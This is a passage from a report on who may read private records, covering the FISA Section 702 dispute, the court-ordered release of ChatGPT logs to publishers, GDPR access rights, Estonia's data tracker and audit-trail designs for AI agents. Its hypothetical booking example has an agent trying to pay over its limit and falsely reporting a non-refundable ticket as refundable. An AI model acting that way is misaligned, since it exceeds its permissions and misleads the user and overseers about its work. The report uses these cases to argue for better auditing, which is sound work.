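Collection continues anyway, because the surveillance court authorises it for a year at a time and the law keeps each authorisation in force until it expires, even if the statute lapses (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The current authorisation ends on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The FBI's search rules are part of the same yearly approval, so they presumably still apply.

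In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but by 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and more than 25 other organisations objected to adding it without a proper debate and vote. An amendment requiring a warrant failed in the House by one vote in 2024. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. The proposed warrant requirement would protect only US persons, so the FBI could still search for a foreigner's messages without a warrant.

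Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing Section 702 and illegally concealing a court's criticism of it. The 2024 act gives the government 180 days to review the surveillance court's significant rulings for release. The court's March 2026 order, which authorises the current collection, was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

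## Court-ordered access to ChatGPT conversations

In a New York copyright case, judges decided in advance who could read 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which is the kind of prior review that critics of the FBI's searches want for Americans' messages. The users who wrote the conversations had no part in the argument.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and a judicial panel combined many of them in 2025 under federal district judge Sidney Stein. Magistrate judge Ona Wang handles disputes over discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant evidence.

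The publishers wanted the logs because they might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. Conversations about other subjects are also relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. A court weighing that defence considers what the copies are used for and whether they harm the market for the originals.

### Keeping the chats that users deleted

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting possible evidence. Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required it from then on to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law called for deletion.

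OpenAI (2025) objected the next day that the order meant disregarding its "legal, contractual, regulatory, and ethical commitments" to hundreds of millions of people. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), Wang told a hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public. Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people who delete chats about their health or marriage do so for other reasons, but nobody can check what a chat contained once it is gone.

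The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties had agreed to, ended the duty on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It therefore had to keep a chat that a user in the United States deleted in July 2025, but not one that a user in Belgium deleted. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, most of which look like small news sites.

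### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The publishers had asked in May 2024 for logs related to their own articles. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it could not simply search for these, because it compresses old conversations and must unpack each one before searching it. The two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

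The publishers chose the conversations in August 2025 from a list that showed limited details such as dates. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as random and covering December 2022 to November 2024. These accounts can both be true if the publishers picked at random. The sample left out business customers. It also can't have included anything saved under the preservation order, which began six months after the sample's last date.

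In October the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to hand over only those related to the publishers' articles. It proposed to find them with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that a conversation shares with an article. It would label the rest by type, using programs called classifiers, so that the publishers could see how people used ChatGPT without reading their conversations.

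The publishers and their expert first estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations (200 to 1,200) contained relevant output. They later put the relevant share at 14–24%, citing a paper that classed that share of conversations as "seeking information". OpenAI (2025) replied that this category also covers questions such as how to poach an egg.

Wang sided with the publishers in the *Order* of 7 November, relying on the court's existing protective order, OpenAI's "exhaustive" removal of identifying details, and a California case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a whole sample of 5 million records. OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily. In December Wang declined to reconsider and told OpenAI to give the same conversations to the authors who were suing it.

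Stein affirmed the magistrate judge's orders on 5 January 2026, writing that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under that test, a magistrate judge's decision can stand even if the district judge would have decided differently. OpenAI says it has complied.

### Who had the better argument

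OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 insider-trading case in which the SEC sought thousands of wiretapped conversations from the defendants. An appeals court held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to relevant conversations, because hundreds of innocent people were on the recordings. OpenAI (2025) argued that the same reasoning protected ChatGPT's users, who could not object for themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the wiretaps recorded identifiable people who did not know anyone was listening.

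OpenAI also accused the Times of a double standard. The newspaper had successfully resisted handing over 82,150 logs of its own use of OpenAI's models, partly by invoking reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential work. Some of the 20 million conversations probably also came from journalists, but no one claimed the privilege on their behalf.

The publishers' strongest argument was that OpenAI's plan would let the company they accused help decide which evidence they saw. Even an honest selection can leave out a lot, as METR and Redwood found in 2026. N-gram matching would also miss a summary that conveyed a whole article in different words. The publishers added that negotiating search terms would reveal their legal strategy. In a statement to Fox News, a Times spokesperson denied that any user's privacy was at risk (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions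 of users' privacy*).

Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, criticized OpenAI, saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't help the people whose chats OpenAI had already stored.

The publishers had good reason to want a large sample, but not to read all of it. If only one conversation in 100,000 contains a copied article, experts need millions of conversations to find a useful number, and software can do that search. They need far fewer to estimate what people generally use ChatGPT for. By Cochran's formula, a standard way to calculate sample sizes that OpenAI had relied on earlier in the case, 10,000 random conversations are enough to estimate any percentage to within about one percentage point, with 95%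 confidence. Wang could have let the publishers' experts search all 20 million conversations on a closed system, then open only the matches and a random 10,000. This would have kept OpenAI from choosing the evidence and left more than 99.9% of the conversations unread.

### Another 88 million conversations

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million, and to agree with the publishers on how to remove identifying details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright cases. OpenAI had only recently discovered these sets (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). They may be more useful to the publishers than the first 20 million logs because they date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text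 (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Their main evidence is an OpenAI employee's testimony, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) notes that most of it is blacked out in the public file, so outsiders can't judge the claim. If the claim is true, OpenAI could have found the matching conversations in 2024, and the fight over millions of users' chats might have been largely avoidable.

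By early November the publishers were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide issues without a trial (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### How well the safeguards protect a user

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected users' privacy sufficiently. Limits on who may read the conversations, and where, protect it further. Suppose Grace, the only midwife in a small town in Maine, asked ChatGPT in 2024 how to handle a dispute with the local hospital over a medical error.

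**Sampling** makes it unlikely that anyone will see this conversation. The court was told of tens of billions of logs. If there were 20 billion, a sample of 20 million would include one in 1,000. But if Grace had 1,000 conversations with ChatGPT, there would be about a 63% chance that the sample included at least one of them. Sampling therefore protects occasional users much better than heavy ones. A court can also enlarge the sample later, as the March order did when it brought the total to 108 million.

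**De-identification**, the removal of details that identify a person, is meant to stop readers from recognising Grace or searching for her by name. OpenAI's process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, and OpenAI said it would also remove passwords. But her conversation would still describe the only midwife in a small town and her quarrel with its hospital, so a reader who knew the area could identify her.

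OpenAI's witnesses swore that the process was not designed to remove private but non-identifying information, such as medical details, source code or trading strategies. After Wang's order, the company said it would strengthen the process. OpenAI's later *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* also mentions removing "other private information". The law firm Anderson Kill considers it unclear how thorough the removal is.

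In 2006, AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. The case is the usual warning that people can be identified even after their names are removed. AOL had grouped each person's searches under one number, so the reporters could combine clues from many of them. A single ChatGPT conversation normally contains fewer clues, but some people paste in a whole CV. The court could have measured this risk by asking an independent team to try to identify the writers of, say, 1,000 conversations.

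The protective order limits what the recipients may do with the evidence. It prevents the Times from publishing Grace's conversation, and a court can punish anyone who breaks it. It cannot stop the lawyers and consultants from learning what she wrote, which is why the appeals court in *Rajaratnam* found such an order insufficient. It also does little to prevent theft, and Grace could hardly report a breach if she didn't know her conversation was in the sample.

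**The readers** are the Times's outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hire, according to OpenAI. This keeps the conversations away from reporters who might want to write about them. Wang later extended access to the authors' side. Her November order does not require a query log, so it would not help anyone discover that a consultant had searched for the midwife out of curiosity.

Where the conversations are kept matters because a stolen hard drive could expose all of them at once. The publishers had asked for a hard drive or a "dedicated private cloud", according to *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary. OpenAI wanted a secure environment and says it now restricts copying and printing. A reader can still memorise a passage or photograph the screen. If OpenAI runs the environment, the publishers' work is stored on their opponent's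 computers, an arrangement that had already caused trouble once.

### The searches that OpenAI's engineers erased

In autumn 2024 OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on two virtual machines (computers simulated by software). The publishers' lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. Austin (2024) reports that on 14 November OpenAI engineers erased all the search data the publishers had stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but the publishers said they had to repeat weeks of work at significant cost (Yadav 2024, *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder*).

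OpenAI blames the publishers, saying they asked for a change to the machine's setup that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive. It says they should not have been storing their searches there, that "No actual data was lost", and that they only had to run the searches again.

The two accounts disagree about who was at fault, but in both, the publishers had to redo searches because of a change to a machine they did not control. OpenAI's training data survived, but the publishers lost their organised record of what they had found in it, which an examiner can't recover from the company. Nothing suggests that the engineers did this on purpose, though an examiner would lose just as much if they had. A less honest company could stage a similar "accident" to delay an investigation until the investigators' funding ran out or a legal deadline passed.

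Examiners should therefore keep a second copy of their work somewhere the company cannot reach. This conflicts only partly with the ban on copying, because they could copy their search terms, code and the ID numbers of the records they found without copying the text of those records. They could then rebuild the results in hours. For notes that quote private text, a neutral party could hold an encrypted backup that only the examiners can open.

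### If the records came from agents

The New York orders concern consumers' conversations with ChatGPT. Agents' transcripts would be harder to hand over safely. Suppose Grace asks an agent to find a letter from her lawyer in her inbox and forward it to her union. The transcript might contain forty e-mails the agent opened while searching, a staff rota showing which colleagues were off sick, and an access token for her mailbox.

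The token is the most urgent problem, because anyone who finds it may be able to read Grace's mail until it expires. Automatic filters can miss some tokens, so it is safest to cancel every credential before anyone reads the transcript. OpenAI could cancel its own credentials, but it would have to warn Grace or her e-mail company about the one for her mailbox.

The forty e-mails belong partly to people who may never have used ChatGPT. Unlike Grace, who chose to type her question into it, her colleagues did not choose to have their sick leave copied into a log. The letter from Grace's lawyer is probably privileged, so an opponent in court would normally have no right to read it, but neither she nor the lawyer would know to object.

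De-identification would also remove more of the evidence. Who asked ChatGPT for an article doesn't matter in a copyright case, but the recipient's address may decide a case about whether the agent sent the letter to the wrong person. Replacing each address with the same code every time it appears would still show that the letter had not gone to the union, but it would also let a reader follow one person through the whole collection, as the CAT's customer codes do.

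A random sample works for finding copied articles because the experts can judge each conversation separately, but agents can spread one plan across many runs. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board in July 2026, and a random sample of one run in 1,000 would have included about one of them. A court investigating such an incident would have to order every connected transcript, so the users involved would lose the protection that sampling gives to nearly everyone else.

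## What account holders can learn about who read their records

ChatGPT's users had no say in who read their conversations for the New York case. In Europe, people can at least ask afterwards who read their records. Ana could ask the travel company for the record of what its agent did for her and for a list of everyone who has read it. She would probably get most of the record but only part of the list.

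### Reading your own agent's trail

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation must also explain why it uses the data, how long it expects to keep them, and who has received them. It normally has a month to answer.

In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts. Ana's copy should therefore contain her instruction, her payments and probably the agent's note that a fare with a change fee was close enough to what she wanted. The copy must reproduce the data faithfully, so a general summary is not enough. The company can withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people, but it can't withhold everything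 on those grounds.

Only people have this right. If the account holder is a company, it has to rely on its contract.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, but not to a copy of the records. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and it seriously affects someone, that person can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Samira, the rejected warehouse applicant, could ask the supermarket chain whether the agent's score decided her application. The right covers decisions that a human approved, which the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions may not cover.

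Ana can't use Article 86, because her travel company's agent is not high-risk. Samira may have to wait until December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk recruitment systems start to apply. Even then she would not get the other applicants' scores.

Some products let users get their records without a formal request. ChatGPT and Claude have let users download their conversations for years, and coding agents such as Claude Code save transcripts on the user's own computer. These files contain what the user and the system wrote, but they don't list the employees or contractors who have read it. They are also more useful to a programmer than to a traveller who wants to know whether she can still cancel. Of the 63 papers and documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only two clearly described how to recover from an agent's mistake.

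### Different views of one booking

Shi and DiFranzo want separate views for different readers because a full transcript may expose secrets and a short summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. Applied to Ana's booking, the needs they list might look like this:

| Reader | What they need | In Ana's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Detailed steps, errors and the state of the system | The full run, with her name and passport number replaced by codes |
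| Operator | Current warning signs | An alert that the agent tried to pay more than the limit |
| Auditor | Permissions, the rules in force and the origin of each record | The €400 permission, the refused payment and the airline's own record |
| User | Important actions and what she can still change | A non-refundable ticket for €389, with the fee for changing it |
| Someone else affected | The action that involved them, who authorised it and how to correct it | For a fellow passenger, only the part about their own seat |

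The user's view needs the most care. If the company built it from the agent's final message, Ana would see her ticket listed as refundable. The company should use the airline's record instead and let her open the entries behind each line. It could also add a list of outside readers, which Shi and DiFranzo do not include among a user's needs.

### Checking who is asking

A password doesn't prove who is using an account. If Ana shares hers with a husband she is leaving, he could use the trail to see where she slept on Wednesday night and that she had been to a hospital. The GDPR lets a company ask for more proof of identity when it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. The travel company could require a new sign-in with Ana's own phone or national digital identity before releasing a full transcript. Demanding a passport scan from everyone would create another store of sensitive documents.

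If a family openly shares an account, the company could record who gave each instruction and release to each person only the runs they started.

If Ana's employer supplied the agent for business trips, it would be the account holder and could often read the whole trail. Ana would keep her right to her own data, but she would have to ask her employer for it. An employer that reads its staff's transcripts might learn about an illness or a job search, so employees need a list of readers at least as much as consumers do.

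Ana might also want her sister or a lawyer to read the trail for her. The company would have to check the representative's identity and the limits of their authority. Estonia has a state register for such permissions. The draft law *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (July 2026) would extend it to companies that want to share their data with other companies. Each entry would show who gave consent, which data it covers, and when it begins and ends. The travel company could record the same details for Ana's sister, so that the sister's access ends once the dispute over the ticket is settled.

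### The bank customer who asked who had looked

J.M. worked for Pankki S, a Finnish bank, and was also its customer. In 2014 he learned that staff had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. On 29 May 2018, four days after the GDPR took effect, he asked the bank who had looked at his data, on which dates and why.

The bank explained why its staff had read J.M.'s records but did not name the employees involved. One of the customers J.M. advised was the creditor of a person with J.M.'s surname. The bank's internal auditors wanted to know whether J.M. was that person, which could have meant a conflict of interest, and the check cleared him. Finland's data protection authority sided with the bank, reasoning that the log of who had read the records was data about the employees, not about J.M. He went to a Finnish court, which asked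 the Court of Justice what Article 15 covers.

In June 2023 the Court ruled that J.M. had a right to the dates and purposes of the searches, even though they took place before the GDPR applied. The date lets a customer check whether a search was lawful at the time. The number of searches helps the customer judge whether the bank's explanation is true, since checking a surname might take two or three searches but is unlikely to take forty. The bank may have to provide a copy of the log entries if the customer needs one to get this information.

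Names are harder to obtain because they are also the employees' personal data. Article 15 makes organisations disclose the "recipients" of data, but the Court held that employees who follow their employer's instructions are not recipients. A customer can get their names only if he needs them to exercise his rights effectively, and the employees' rights must also be considered. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but did not claim that staff had acted on their own initiative. The Court pointed him back to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs from the bank.

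This protects honest employees, but it creates a problem for a customer who suspects that a former partner looked up his records. An employee who looks up an ex is not following instructions, so the Court's reason for withholding names doesn't apply to her. Yet the customer may need to see the name to realise what happened, because the authority could read it without recognising it. To address this, the customer could give the authority the names of people he worries about, and the authority could check them against the log.

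The identities of outside readers are less protected than those of employees. The Court had already ruled in January 2023 that people can learn which specific recipients received their data. If Ana asked, the travel company would have to name any auditing firm it had let read her trail.

Regulators are an exception, because under Article 4 of the GDPR a public authority that receives data for a particular inquiry does not count as a recipient. The companies in the Belgian recruitment case might therefore not have to tell Samira that an authority had read her application. She could ask the authority directly if she knew which one it was.

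### How Estonia's data tracker works

Estonian residents can see many such readings without making a request. Since 2017 a data tracker on the state portal, eesti.ee, has shown them which organisations consulted their records, when, and in principle why. It covers government databases, so it would not show who at a private bank had looked at J.M.'s file.

*State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders* (Statsenko, 2025), a bachelor's thesis, explains that when a resident opens the tracker, the portal requests log entries from each participating database. The requests travel over X-Road, the network that Estonian information systems use to exchange data. The portal displays the entries without saving them, so there is no central store of everyone's dealings with the state that could be stolen. The weakness is that a resident sees only what each database recorded and returned,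 because each database writes its own log and builds its own connection, following a protocol from the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* service.

Most databases do not take part. In August 2025, Statsenko listed 15 that did. The state's catalogue showed about 1,100 in use at the time, though many of those hold no personal data. Statsenko's list did not include the databases for border control, vehicles, courts and employment.

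The entries can also be hard to understand. Statsenko's tracker showed that a health agency had made an "INDIVIDUAL EXTENDED INFO QUERY BY PERSONAL CODE". The authority's guidance gives almost the same wording as an example of bad practice. Its good example names a doctor and the prescription the doctor viewed, which is more than the *Pankki S* ruling would normally require. According to the University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, the tracker does not show which data fields someone read. It also does not log searches for a person's digital prescriptions if there are none, so a colleague could learn that the person has none without the search being recorded.

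The tracker sends no alerts, so people have to remember to look. Statsenko wrote a phone app that checks for new entries and notifies the user. He also found a gap in a separate log kept by E-File, the system for court and criminal cases. In May 2025 Finnish officials told him they had requested his Estonian criminal record, but the log showed no such request.

The draft law would make the tracker compulsory from January 2028 for databases connected to X-Road, except those that do not use Estonian personal codes and those set up to carry out international agreements. The organisation that made a search would normally supply the entry because it knows why it searched, according to *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas and colleagues, 2026), the official explanation of the draft. If the data went to a private company, the state database that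 released them would supply the entry instead, so that residents need not depend on the company.

### What residents have caught, and what they missed

The tracker exposed a widespread fault soon after it opened. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reported that when a family doctor opened a patient's data, the system also displayed the patient's close relatives and their personal codes. Those relatives could find entries from doctors they had not visited. The Data Protection Inspectorate credited the tracker with showing that many institutions ran broader searches than they needed. Some of these institutions began to correct their systems.

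Estonia has also punished individuals for snooping. NJORD's *Protect your client, employee, and yourself* mentions fines for a police officer and a medical officer who had searched out of curiosity. Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer* lists a €48 fine from August 2020 for an officer who used a police database for private research. Pope (2020), in *Trust and accountability patterns in digital government*, cites a medical worker who helped a police officer check up on a spouse. These cases are weaker evidence for Estonia's tracker than the faulty searches are, because employers can also discover snooping from their own logs.

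Maarja Kirss of the Data Protection Inspectorate described the tracker as partly preventive in a Plantera interview, *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*. Fines are typically no more than €100, so any deterrent comes mostly from officials knowing that the person whose records they search may see the search. That is plausible, but searches that officials decided not to make can't be counted.

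The more people a snooper looks up, the more likely he is to be noticed. Pope reported about 30,000 visits to the tracker a month, in a country of 1.3 million. Suppose one person in 50 would check the tracker and recognise an unjustified entry. An official who looked up one neighbour would then have a 2% chance of being noticed, while one who looked up 100 people would have about an 87% chance of being noticed by at least one of them. Residents are therefore more likely to expose habitual snoopers and faulty systems than a single search, unless the victim already has a reason to check.

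Account holders can't expose searches that the tracker leaves out. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that the country's Financial Intelligence Unit read about 2,000 bank statements without legal authority, using the enforcement register through which agencies query banks. Ülle Madise, the Chancellor of Justice, announced the unlawful access. Account holders could not have spotted it because the register passed on the queries without storing their content. ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reports that agencies made tens of thousands of bank inquiries in the register's first 14 months.

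Bill papers from the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, proposed requiring agencies to join the tracker before using the register. *Täitmisregister ja andmejälgija* (2025), a letter to the justice minister, welcomed such changes and argued that people have a constitutional right to know which of their data the state views.

### Police logs that the suspect cannot read

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive relies on supervisors to read police database logs, because the person whose record an officer opens may be a suspect. Article 25 requires these databases to log when someone collects, changes, consults, discloses, combines or deletes personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible and who received the data. Police forces must show the logs to the data protection authority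 on request. Older systems had until May 2023 to comply, or May 2026 in exceptional cases.

The directive does not require officers to type a reason for each search. Its preamble suggests that a reviewer should be able to work out the justification from the officer's identity. This may be enough to catch a traffic officer who opens a murder file, but it is much less useful against a burglary detective who reads about a break-in at his neighbour's house. The FBI's rule that analysts must write down the facts before searching for an American gives a reviewer more to check.

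Member states can refuse to tell someone about a search while the answer would obstruct an investigation. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf. The authority must tell her at least that it has made the necessary checks and that she has a right to go to court. It may leave out what it found, so she could get the same reply whether an officer had read her file lawfully or nobody had opened it.

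### Telling people later

The usual compromise is to keep a search secret while disclosure could do harm and tell the person afterwards. If Estonian tax investigators look up a suspected fraudster, an entry in the tracker could prompt him to move his money. Under the draft law, investigators who had legally restricted his right to know would send the entry only once the restriction ended. Until then, the database that released the data could not show its own entry either, because that would also warn him.

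Sepp and colleagues reject a general exemption for databases that contain secret searches, because almost any database might contain some. They also specify that the body restricting the person's rights, not the authority that runs the tracker, decides when to show the entry. That body knows the investigation best, but it has the most to lose if the search was improper. The draft sets no maximum delay. Restricted entries do not reach the tracker until the restriction ends, so its operator can't count overdue ones.

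US wiretap law has a better safeguard. The people named in a wiretap order must normally be notified within 90 days after the order ends, and investigators who want more time must persuade a judge. A similar rule for agents' logs would set a deadline for the regulator to notify people and require someone outside the investigation to approve any extension.

Notice also depends on the log surviving. Keppi (2025), writing for the Data Protection Inspectorate in *Kind request for information*, explained that Estonia has no uniform retention period for logs. The draft law would keep entries visible for three years unless a database's own rules set a shorter period. Its text appears to count the three years from the search, whereas Sepp and colleagues count them from the entry's publication. If the period starts with a secret search, an investigation lasting three years could use it up before the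 person sees the entry. When the European Commission examines a model with the logging switched off, there may be no entry to disclose.

Some people are hard to notify. The tracker finds entries by Estonian personal code, so foreigners without one can't use it. Agents' transcripts also mention people who never had an account, such as colleagues whose e-mails an agent opened. If the company has removed their names to protect them, it would have to identify them again to notify them. A public notice describing the investigation and the kinds of records involved would avoid that, but few of these people would see it.

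AI readers could also produce too many notices. METR and Redwood's investigators had a model go through about 1,300 transcripts twelve times, and a regulator might search millions of customers' records the same way. If every automated pass added an entry to Ana's list, she could find hundreds and overlook the one that mattered. The list should separate records that software scanned and passed over from those that a person opened or a model quoted or summarised for a person. The full query log should still keep every pass, so that a reviewer can check whether the software searched for Ana by name.

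## Technical designs for credentials, tamper-evident logs and query records

Ana can trust a list of who read her records only if a system recorded each reading as it happened. The travel company could build such a system from four parts: a trail that nobody can alter unnoticed, credentials for the readers, a gateway that checks the credentials and answers queries, and a log of those queries. Engineers have worked out the trail in far more detail than the other three parts.

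### What the 2026 drafts specify about readers

Two Internet drafts from 2026 describe audit trails for AI agents. Internet drafts are proposals submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They lapse after six months unless renewed.

In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the user's software, the agent and each outside service record their own part of a run, and a shared identifier links the parts. The payment service would log Ana's €455 request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent recorded. A separate auditing service signs and stores the records. It can also register them in a transparency log, an append-only list in which every reader sees the same history.

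*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies the format of a single record, with eleven required fields that include the time, the agent, the type of action and the outcome. One of the five permitted outcomes is "denied", so an auditor could find Ana's refused payment quickly. But the record may contain only fingerprints of inputs and outputs, not the raw text, so the auditor would learn about the refusal but not the €455. A company that wants to keep the originals must put them in a separate system "with appropriate access controls", which the draft leaves the company to define.

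| | Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Sharif |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the records | User's software, agent and outside services | Agent |
| Protection against changes | Signatures and a transparency log | Hash chain, optional signatures |
| Private content | Can be replaced by a fingerprint or encrypted for one auditor | Kept in a separate system |
| Reader's credential | An "authorized auditor", with no format for the authorisation | Not specified |
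| Record of what readers opened | Not among the four record types | Not among the seven action types |

Both drafts are designed to detect misconduct by the agent and give the auditor convincing evidence, which explains the empty rows. The published versions expired on 29 September (Sharif) and 19 November (Kuehlewind and Birkholz).

### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash or fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

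In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Sharif's formula is:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS arranges a record's fields in a standard way, so two computers holding the same record calculate the same hash. The last step, hex, writes the hash as text.

The refused payment is the sixth entry in Ana's trail, and the seventh entry contains its hash. If a manager changes "refused" to "approved", the sixth entry no longer matches that hash. To hide the change, the manager would have to replace the hash in the seventh entry, which changes the seventh entry's own hash, then do the same in the eighth, and so on to the end of the trail.

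A computer can do all of that for a trail of eleven entries in well under a second, so a chain protects Ana only if someone outside the company holds a recent hash to compare it with. Sharif recommends storing a hash of each finished session in a separate append-only system. Signatures also help, because a third party can check them without relying on the company's software. Nian and colleagues rank signed entries as the strongest of four levels of protection, followed by hash-chained entries, append-only storage and no protection. But if the manager also controls the signing key, they can sign the new version.

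A hash chain alone can't expose tampering with its final entry, because no later entry holds that entry's hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, changed or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and the chain alone exposed the tampering at all but the last. In Ana's trail, the final entry is the false message that her ticket was refundable, which is the entry the company would most like to change.

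When privacy law requires a company to erase an entry, Sharif's format replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, so the chain stays intact. However, the next entry's hash covers the original record, not the tombstone, so the chain does not protect the tombstone's date or stated reason. A company could erase the refused payment, attribute the deletion to a privacy request and backdate the tombstone. A reviewer who finds a tombstone should ask to see the privacy request.

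### Proving one entry among 1.2 million

To check an early entry against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every entry in between. That is slow, and it shows the auditor far more than the one entry. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash remains, called the root. The first eight entries of Ana's trail give this tree, where H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined together:

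| Level | Hashes |
| --- | --- |
| Root | H12345678 |
| Groups of four | H1234, H5678 |
| Pairs | H12, H34, H56, H78 |
| Entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Suppose an outside body holds the root and the company shows an auditor the sixth entry, the refusal. The company also supplies three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The auditor then:

1. hashes the entry to get H6
2. joins H5 and H6 and hashes them to get H56
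3. joins H56 and H78 to get H5678
4. joins H1234 and H5678 to get the root, and compares it with the outside body's copy.

If the two roots match, the refusal was in the trail when the outside body received the root, and the auditor has confirmed this without seeing any of the other seven entries.

Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries and 21 hold 2,097,152, so proving that one message belonged to the 1.2 million entries from the OpenAI agents' message board would take at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

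Bindschaedler and colleagues put every hundred events into a tree, which also protected the final entry in their test. They chain the trees' roots together so that nobody can drop a whole tree unnoticed. They then publish the roots and the links between them, but not the events, on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. This is useful when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral record keeper. A regulator probably doesn't need a blockchain, because the law can name a record keeper. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor in advance.

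The system also limits what an auditor can read by encrypting each event with its own key. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot work out the other 997. One drawback is that the company hands over the keys, so it knows exactly which events the auditor is reading. Another is that if a regulator forces the company to surrender a batch's key, the regulator can calculate the key to every event in that batch.

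The system is designed to leave out the agent's written reasoning, because developers may treat it as private or forbid customers to log it. Ana's trail would lack the agent's note that a fare with a change fee "should be close enough", which is the best evidence of why the agent bought the wrong ticket.

### A credential for each kind of reader

The drafts say little about readers' credentials, but the architecture includes an example of an agent's that would adapt well. It names the issuer, the holder, the service it is for, its expiry time and its scope, such as permission to write to a calendar. A reader's credential would also need a purpose and a range of dates. Three people who want to read the travel company's trail might hold these:

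| | Regulator | Auditor | Account holder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer | Regulator's legal department | Accreditation body | Travel company, after Ana signs in with her digital identity |
| Holder | Named case officer | Named employee of the audit firm | Ana |
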